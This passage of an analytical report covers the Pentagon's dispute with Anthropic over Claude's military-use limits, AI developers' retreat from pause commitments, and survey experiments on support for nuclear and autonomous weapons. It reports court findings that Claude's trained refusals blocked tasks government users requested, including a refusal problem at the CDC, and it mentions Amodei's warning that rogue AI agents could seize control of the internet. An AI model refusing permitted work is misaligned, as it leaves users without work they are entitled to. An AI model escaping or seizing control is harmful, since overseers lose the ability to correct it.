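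According to Kramer, the war had turned in Ukraine's favour by July 2026, while the tests in Crimea continued. Russia still occupied Ukrainian territory and was bombing its cities, so the threat had not passed. But Ukraine has set no condition for ending the tests, although it presented its suspension of the landmine treaty as temporary. No binding international rule covers autonomous weapons, though governments were due to discuss negotiating one in Geneva in November 2026. For now, the main formal limit on Ukraine's autonomous drones is a ministry rule that the ministry itself can change.

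## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

The AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Unlike the Ukrainian ministry's rule, these limits were terms of a contract, so the military could not change them alone. The Trump administration responded to the refusal by declaring the company a risk to national security, and two federal courts have disagreed about whether that was legal.

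### From a contract to an ultimatum

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. Both limits applied from the start, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Other restrictions were looser than in the commercial version, and military users could use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. On these terms, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

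In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

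The two sides seemed close at that point. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Common Dreams). But Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's latest offer contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

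The two sides may also have meant different things by the same words. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life. Parnell's assurance about illegal surveillance did not cover this. His phrase about human involvement was also loose, since a commander who launches a drone that picks its own targets is involved in the attack without approving the target.

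Amodei refused the terms on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo completed on 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. In it, he called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here".

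### The government's legal tools

The government had several ways to act against a developer that held to a limit, and it used all but one of them.

| Tool | What it does | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | Lets an agency buy from a company that accepts its terms | The Pentagon began replacing Claude, and Anthropic did not contest its right to do so |
| Section 3252, a military procurement law | Excludes a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems | Hegseth used it, and a California court found this unlawful in August |
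| Section 4713, part of a 2018 supply-chain law | Excludes a supplier's information technology from an agency's contracts and subcontracts | Hegseth used it, and an appeals court upheld this in September |
| Public orders by the president and Hegseth | Told all agencies to stop using Claude and military contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic | The California court found them to be unconstitutional retaliation |
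| Defense Production Act | Lets the president direct private companies to meet national defence needs | Hegseth only threatened to use it |

The government could try to use the Defense Production Act to obtain the unrestricted model, whereas its other tools only remove or punish the supplier. Amodei called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security. The government could make both threats while bargaining, but it could hardly have justified both in court. No court has had to decide whether the Act can force a developer to drop a safeguard.

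Congress wrote section 3252 out of concern about attacks through the global technology supply chain. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". According to Amodei, no American company had received the label before.

### Why the courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under section 4713 can go only to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one.

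Part of the difference comes from the statutes. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while Section 4713 refers to "any person" and adds "otherwise manipulate". The majority in Washington held that a company can manipulate a product without any bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". On the majority's reading, she wrote, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a supply-chain risk. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson seems right about how far the definition reaches.

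Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. Anthropic also cannot see what users ask, and it had no technical means to enforce the two limits. The government then argued instead that the real danger was a sabotaged update, although the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

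In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas relied instead on what Anthropic trains Claude to refuse. He wrote that such restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing tasks government users requested. Lin described one problem with refusals in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control was using the ordinary commercial model, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it.

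These findings are compatible, because a developer shapes a model's behaviour before deployment, even if it cannot access the model afterwards. A military buyer has good reason to worry about unexpected refusals from any model trained to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The courts' conclusions on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She cited Michael's complaint about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and his friendly email of 4 March. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI. Lin had more direct evidence of retaliation because she was also judging the public orders of 27 February, in which Trump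 called the company "radical left" and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance".

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

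MeriTalk reported in April that the split left Anthropic unable to win Pentagon contracts and barred contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, but contractors could still use it elsewhere and other agencies could remain customers. The September ruling seems to leave that division in place. Meanwhile, officials were discussing cooperation with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports in April said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

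### The Pentagon's own rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon already had a policy, Directive 3000.09, on the subject of the first of Anthropic's two limits. The directive does not require a human in the loop, so a drone that hunts for its own targets can comply if it passes the senior officials' reviews and a commander exercises enough judgment in launching it. "Any lawful use" would therefore allow such a drone, while Anthropic's limit would rule it out.

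The directive also gives less protection than a contract because the Pentagon can amend it without anyone else's consent. It lets the deputy defence secretary waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update that the White House ordered in 2026.

Hegseth has meanwhile moved to expand the use of autonomous systems. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reported on 30 September that the new command would be the military's twelfth combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that run American operations. An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command would give one part of the military a strong interest in getting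 autonomous weapons approved, though creating it does not loosen the directive.

### Other developers and the war with Iran

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break on 27 February. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal message that later leaked. He was an angry competitor, so his description is weak evidence of what the contract contained. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

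Anthropic had little leverage because, as Hegseth remarked, he had many other suppliers. A limit that only one developer keeps will mostly change which model the military uses. It could still delay a dangerous use if the rival models are worse, and Hegseth credited Claude with "exquisite capabilities".

Little public evidence shows how American forces used AI models against Iran in 2026. According to Fox News, the military confirmed that it had used "advanced AI tools" and said humans made the final decisions, but did not name Claude. In his memo of 2 March, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude "during a time of active military operations". He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software supplier. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. None of this establishes that Claude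 helped select targets in Iran.

If people did approve every attack, the operations stayed within Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare. But the limit would not have prevented the hurried approval that Azhnyuk described, in which an officer accepts a list of a thousand targets. The military's statement does not show how much time or independent information its officers had.

### Who should decide

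The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain the armed forces, but nobody elected Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses". For example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a limit, but an officer under missile attack could not wait for that call.

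Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and it offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Refusing to sell a product for one purpose does not give a company control over military decisions. The refusal would be closer to a veto if the military could not replace Anthropic or if every developer insisted on the same limit, but by Hegseth's own account, neither was true in February 2026. Accountability is therefore a good reason for the Pentagon to buy elsewhere, but it does not justify forbidding thousands of contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

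Anthropic's best argument on autonomous weapons is that today's models are too unreliable to run fully autonomous ones. Amodei did not oppose such weapons in principle. He called the partly autonomous ones used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He said that the Pentagon had not taken up his offer of joint research to improve reliability. Requiring that use be lawful does not solve the reliability problem, because a model can mistake friendly soldiers for the enemy while carrying out a lawful order.

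The Pentagon could answer that it tests its weapons and doesn't have to take a seller's word about them. Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails, and the Pentagon knows more about combat, so neither should judge alone. A limit that ended once a particular weapon passed tests both sides accepted would have met each side's stated concerns. It would not have settled the argument over surveillance, because there Amodei mainly feared what governments could do with models that work well.

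### Whether this was an override

The United States faced no acute threat. Iran could kill American soldiers but could not conquer or destroy the country, and the Pentagon had made its demand months before the war. The government's main complaint was about who had authority over the military. Michael mentioned "the threat environment" in one email, but Lin found the reference "elliptical".

The case also fits the first condition poorly. Anthropic had recorded its fears, and it kept its limits even though it expected the government's measures to cost it billions of dollars in revenue. That same month, however, it weakened a separate promise to pause dangerous work. The officials who wanted the limits removed had expressed little concern about long-term danger, apart from Hegseth's one word, "understandable". In the atomic bomb project, by contrast, some of the people who feared the weapon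 also built it.

The war did affect how closely the courts checked the government. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. It weighed Anthropic's financial losses against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If judges defer this much in a war that does not threaten the country's survival, a developer could expect even less help from them in one that does.

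## AI developers' promises to pause and the behaviour of rivals

Two days before refusing the Pentagon's final terms, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause work on more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It argued that a company pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already added clauses to their safety policies that let them relax a safeguard if a rival goes ahead without it.

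### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic (2023) first promised to pause in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels by how much they could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each level required stricter security and testing than the one below. If Anthropic became able to build a model before it could meet the requirements for that model's level, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It designed its tests to give warning before a model became dangerous, and it promised to manage its finances so it could afford to pause.

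Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed one exception, which comes close to Walzer's supreme emergency. In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially if AI could help to stop the danger. It would first consult governments, and it would make its case in public as far as possible.

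It was never entirely clear how firmly the promise bound Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, describes it as a commitment to pause. In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) wrote more cautiously that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. The board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body.

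Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (14 May 2025) still contained the words "we will pause training", but Anthropic now stated in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that in that case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The calculation at the start has the same structure, because the first adopter adds 40 units of expected harm and the second only 10. Anthropic had rejected this reasoning in 2023, when its exception was narrower and required both a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe.

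The same version weakened a safeguard without reference to rivals. One security standard no longer had to prevent theft by employees with direct access to the models. Anthropic made this change in the same month it first applied the standard. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that they hardly affected the risk.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the company's own plans from a more ambitious list of measures for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up its promise to pause before that promise was tested, much as Finland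 left the landmine treaty in peacetime.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had little to do with rivals. It said that tests had become too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to provide some of the protections the policy would eventually have required. But the original policy prescribed a pause if Anthropic could not provide those protections. Anthropic could therefore expect to have to pause, and only its argument about rivals explains why it no longer promised to.

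Anthropic still promises to hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors are safer than it is. It concedes that it will often lack such information, and it has promised nothing for cases where it is unsure. American physicists kept working on the atomic bomb partly because they overestimated Germany's bomb programme, and a developer could make the same kind of mistake about its rivals while keeping to this policy.

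In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other cases, and described this as a clarification (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, says that the company "would strongly consider pausing".

### The competitor clauses of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It set one limit on the risk of models the company would release and a higher limit on the risk of models it would continue to develop. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* welcomed this arrangement. Under the April 2025 version, models with "High" capability need safeguards before release, and those with "Critical" capability also need them during development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company's leaders to reject the recommendations of its internal safety advisers, and a committee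 of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

In the April revision, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the revision had singled out this line.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, identifies levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections. If a model approached such a level before the protections were ready, the company would pause development or deployment or take other precautions. In the revision of 4 February 2025, the company added that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some protections do society little good if only one company applies them.

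The table compares what each document says about rivals.

| Document | What would release the company from a safeguard | Conditions it set for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and explain the decision publicly where possible |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers failing to adopt similar measures | None stated |
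| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it adds no meaningful risk, and remain more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | A rival passing, or about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
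| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | No release needed, because the industry-wide measures are only recommendations | Publish regular reports on the risks of its models |

OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding of the competitor clauses, but they include no minimum level of safeguards, so the least careful developer can still set the standard. Suppose two companies have safeguards rated 80 out of 100 and a third releases a comparable model with safeguards rated 30. Each of the first two could drop to 31 and remain more protective than the third. Each could also argue that its change added little risk, since a more dangerous system was already available. OpenAI does not have to use the clause this way, and public announcements would expose a company that did.

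### Google's pledge on weapons

On the day Google DeepMind revised its framework, Google also removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons, for other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It had made the pledge in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, gave the reason in a company blog post. They described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

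This is closer to a wartime argument than anything in the three safety frameworks, because the rivals it describes include states. But the contest is for leadership, and no enemy is expected to conquer anyone within a few years. The argument also does not explain why weapons in particular had become acceptable, since a democracy can lead in AI while some of its companies decline military work.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said of the old bans, "Boy oh boy has that changed," in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic's two limits on military use were therefore what remained of a much broader restraint across the industry.

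### Whether a lone pause helps the wrong people

According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

The argument depends on whether a careful developer removes more risk than it adds, which nobody has measured. Suppose its own models add 2 points to the world's risk, while its safety research and example remove 3, and it can do this work only with leading models. If it pauses, total risk rises by 1 point. But if its releases also make rivals hurry, adding another 2 points, pausing lowers total risk by 1. Both sides can accept this reasoning and still disagree about how much a safety-minded company speeds up its rivals.

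There is some evidence that one developer's promises can influence rivals and lawmakers. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such documents. But if rivals copy a company's promises, they may also copy its retreat from them, so weakening a promise could do more harm than Anthropic accounts for in its argument.

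Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). One departing employee's account cannot settle the matter, but if competition does have this effect, the harms of staying in the race would outweigh the benefits.

Who would take the lead also matters. The Future of Life Institute gave failing safety grades to xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French). But if Anthropic stopped tomorrow, the first to benefit would be OpenAI and Google, whose safety frameworks resemble its own. The argument that pausing gives careless rivals the lead is therefore much stronger against a long pause than a short one.

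On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known criticism, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the statement as a challenge to Anthropic's branding before the company sold shares to the public.

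The word "quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation. The charge of racing is harder to answer, because the company's own argument requires it to stay near the front. However, the signatories do not share a remedy. They include Nate Soares, who heads an institute that warns of extinction from AI. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they also include Guillaume Verdon, who leads a movement for faster technological progress under the name Beff Jezos. Their agreement shows broad distrust of Anthropic but gives little guidance on whether a pause by one company alone would work.

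Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. His objection holds even if the new policy is better than the old one. People who took a job at Anthropic or defended it in public because of those promises cannot undo that, and they have less reason to believe the company's next promise.

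After Coxon resigned, Anthropic defended itself by saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That may well be true, but the claim compares Anthropic with its rivals rather than with an acceptable level of risk, which was the standard in the 2023 policy.

Anthropic has also asked for rules that would bind everyone. In June 2026 it called for a "slowdown or pause" coordinated across countries, while it and OpenAI continued to release models and prepare to sell shares (The Next Web, *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*). Zelensky similarly asked the United Nations to regulate AI weapons while Ukraine built them. Tham (2026), in *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?*, argues that any effective limits must come from the United States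 and China, the two leaders in AI research.

### A competitor is not an invading army

The AI developers' reasoning resembles Truman's in 1950, when he approved the hydrogen bomb after hearing that the Russians could build one too. In both cases, restraint looked useless because rivals were expected to make progress anyway. The developers had less at stake, though, because an AI company that falls behind loses only customers, staff and influence, and can still publish research, advise governments and catch up later.

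Anthropic says it is concerned about the safety of the world and not its own survival, which makes the argument more respectable but harder to check. Ukrainian commanders could see whether Russian troops were advancing, but nobody can observe what would have happened to global risk if a company had paused, and the company making the estimate earns money if it decides to continue. In 2023 Anthropic dealt with this problem by promising to consult governments before it loosened its rules in an emergency. OpenAI's conditions require a public announcement but leave the judgment to the company.

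The companies had recorded their fears of a long-term danger, and Anthropic did drop a safeguard. But none of these changes counts as an override, because the companies acted under much weaker pressure than war.

### Restraint without a guarantee from rivals

Some developers have nevertheless limited their models unilaterally. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, even though it was behind the American leaders. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Despite the lower score, the model still ranked first among models with downloadable weights in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

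The previous model had scored 33 per cent, however, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement and still released a far better hacking tool than before. Because the weights are public, others can also train the model on the missing material.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The company had withdrawn its promise to pause nine months earlier. In a blog post covered by CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*, Amodei warned that large numbers of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet, possibly within six months, and leaders have less reason to discount a danger that close.

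A pause in general release is easier for Anthropic than the pause in training it promised in 2023. The company loses sales but can still develop its models and use them in its own research, so rivals gain less on it. The announcement is also only days old, and Anthropic can reverse it at any time.

A few days later, in early December, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. While testing unreleased models, both companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In their joint statement of 5 December, they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

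In most of the earlier cases, national security officials wanted the dangerous technology sooner, but here they reportedly asked for less of it, because the weaknesses also exposed American networks. Soviet commanders had a similar reason to refuse an automatic launch system that might have killed them by accident.

The NSA's request was narrower than a halt, because a small team working with the agency would have continued the research in secret. The agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research at all, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Szilard faced this problem in 1939, when a single group in Paris refused to keep its results on chain reactions secret.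 The NSA had only two companies to persuade, but its request did not bind laboratories in other countries.

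## Survey experiments on support for risky weapons

Governments that faced a new threat in 1940 or 1950 were also dealing with new information, divided advisers and the results of their own earlier choices, so the historical record cannot show how much the threat alone changed their decisions. Survey experiments can isolate a single cause. Researchers write a short story about a war, change one detail and randomly assign people to read one of the versions. Any difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be chance therefore comes from the changed detail, though the answers are only opinions about an imaginary war.

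### Support for a nuclear strike

In a 2013 paper, the political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino used this method to test whether Americans regard the use of nuclear weapons as taboo. Washington Monthly's *Americans don’t think that using nuclear weapons is a taboo* (2011), which describes an early version of the paper, explains that a taboo should hold even when breaking it becomes more useful. Respondents considered strikes on Al Qaeda targets in Syria, including a nuclear laboratory. The researchers varied how likely nuclear and conventional weapons were to succeed.

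Relatively few respondents preferred a nuclear strike when a conventional one was equally effective. When the nuclear strike had a 90 per cent chance of success and the conventional one 70 per cent, a small majority preferred the nuclear strike, and a wider gap raised support further. Most of those who still chose conventional weapons were worried about the long-term danger of setting a precedent and had no moral objection to the bomb itself.

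The number of civilian deaths also mattered. A reader's comment under Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) cites a version in which the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed but would kill 25,000 Syrian civilians instead of 100. In that version, 39 per cent preferred the nuclear strike and 52 per cent would have approved of it. Approval is a weaker test of support than preference, because people may accept a strike they would not have ordered themselves.

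Sagan and Valentino (2017) recreated the choice Truman faced in 1945 in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read a scenario in which Iran attacked an American warship in response to sanctions and Congress declared war (Stanford University, *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons*, 2017). The president could either send troops to Tehran and lose 20,000 American lives or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 60 per cent approved of dropping the bomb. The Harvard Crimson (2017) quotes Sagan as saying that approval was almost the same whether the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians or two million.

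In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) used the same story but varied how many American soldiers would die if the ground war continued. They surveyed 2,957 American adults online in September and October 2024. In every version the United States was expected to win the war anyway, and in most the bomb would prevent any further American deaths. The table shows the share who preferred the nuclear strike.

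| Expected American deaths without the bomb | Bomb kills 100,000 civilians | Bomb kills 2 million civilians |
|---|---|---|
| No figure given | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

The group that read no figure answered a month after the others, so the cleanest comparison starts with the group that read of 100 expected deaths, where more than 20 per cent already preferred the bomb. Unlike in the 2017 study, civilian deaths clearly reduced support, but only when thousands of American lives were at stake. Even then, a twentyfold increase in the number of Iranians killed lowered support by only 14 percentage points.

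Personal attitudes mattered as well as the numbers. Slovic and colleagues scored respondents on eight attitudes they considered punitive, such as support for the death penalty. More than 40 per cent of the most punitive group would have used the bomb to save only 100 soldiers. Neither a grave threat nor a large military benefit easily explains that result.

People often reject nuclear weapons when a question mentions no war. In a survey by UMass Amherst, 83 per cent of Americans said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated area. The gap between this result and those of the experiments suggests that many people who would support a permanent rule might also support breaking it. It does not measure how many people changed their minds, because the survey question concerned the law and the experiments concerned a particular war.

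### Support for autonomous weapons

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked Americans how they felt about fully autonomous weapons, without describing any military situation, and about 55 per cent were opposed. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, published an experiment in 2016 that described such situations to some participants. He used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the country. Among those given no extra information, 48 per cent opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure, according to Carpenter's critique on Duck of Minerva.

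Other groups read, for example, that autonomous weapons would protect American troops or were more effective than the alternatives. Horowitz (2016) reports in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, his reply to Carpenter, that support rose significantly when the weapons seemed more necessary. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes him as saying that moral qualms suddenly "go away" once people hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology.

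A later poll suggests a more modest effect. *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (Axios, 2025) reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, conducted in spring 2025. Support for developing AI-enabled weapons was 39 per cent in general and 53 per cent if another country was building them, so nearly half still did not support them in the second case. Axios does not mention random assignment, so the same people may have answered both questions and guessed that the second was meant to change their answer.

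Carpenter objected that Horowitz had given respondents only reasons to favour the weapons. None of his versions mentioned malfunctions, civilian deaths or a greater likelihood of war. She also argued that such experiments measure when people will set their conscience aside, and so cannot show what their conscience tells them. Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure conscience, and that political leaders would frame the issue in similar ways. His design is more useful for studying opinion under threat, because a wartime government would make these arguments. But Carpenter is right that it leaves out the arguments against the weapons, so it probably overstates how far opinion would move in an open debate.

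Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested one of the missing concerns, the risk of hitting civilians by mistake. In June 2022 they gave 999 American adults a story about a United Nations operation against the militant group Boko Haram in Nigeria. To attack a suspected training camp in a village, a commander could use either a drone flown by a pilot or one that chose its own target. Some respondents were told nothing about error rates, some that the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and some that the piloted drone was more likely to do so.

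Only 7 per cent of those who read nothing about errors preferred the autonomous drone. The study reports the other results as odds ratios. Odds are the share of people who give an answer divided by the share who do not, so 7 per cent corresponds to odds of 7 to 93, or about 0.075. Multiplying these odds by each ratio and converting the results back to percentages gives the approximate shares in the table.

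| What respondents read about errors | Odds compared with the row above | Approximate share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7% |
| Both drones equally likely to err | 2.0 times | 13% |
| Autonomous drone somewhat less likely to err | 10.2 times | 61% |
| Autonomous drone much less likely to err | 1.2 times (could be chance) | 66% |

A modest advantage in accuracy therefore accounted for most of the shift in preferences. Part of the initial aversion came from a belief that machines make more mistakes. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents put the risk of misidentification at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. Yet those who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer the pilot, and about a third of the main sample preferred the pilot even when he or she was much more likely to kill the wrong people.

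The researchers also told one group that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths, but this made no significant difference. In another survey, most people thought it was harder to assign responsibility for an autonomous drone's mistakes, but that belief did not predict which drone they chose. These results suggest that the legal problems of the attack in Zaporizhzhia may not by themselves turn the public against such weapons.

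Some of the remaining opposition may be more durable. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) analysed two American surveys and found that people's attitudes often rested on moral conviction, while other attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Better software could persuade people whose objections depend on outcomes, but it doesn't address the objection that no machine should decide to kill.

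### Opinion in countries that live with a threat

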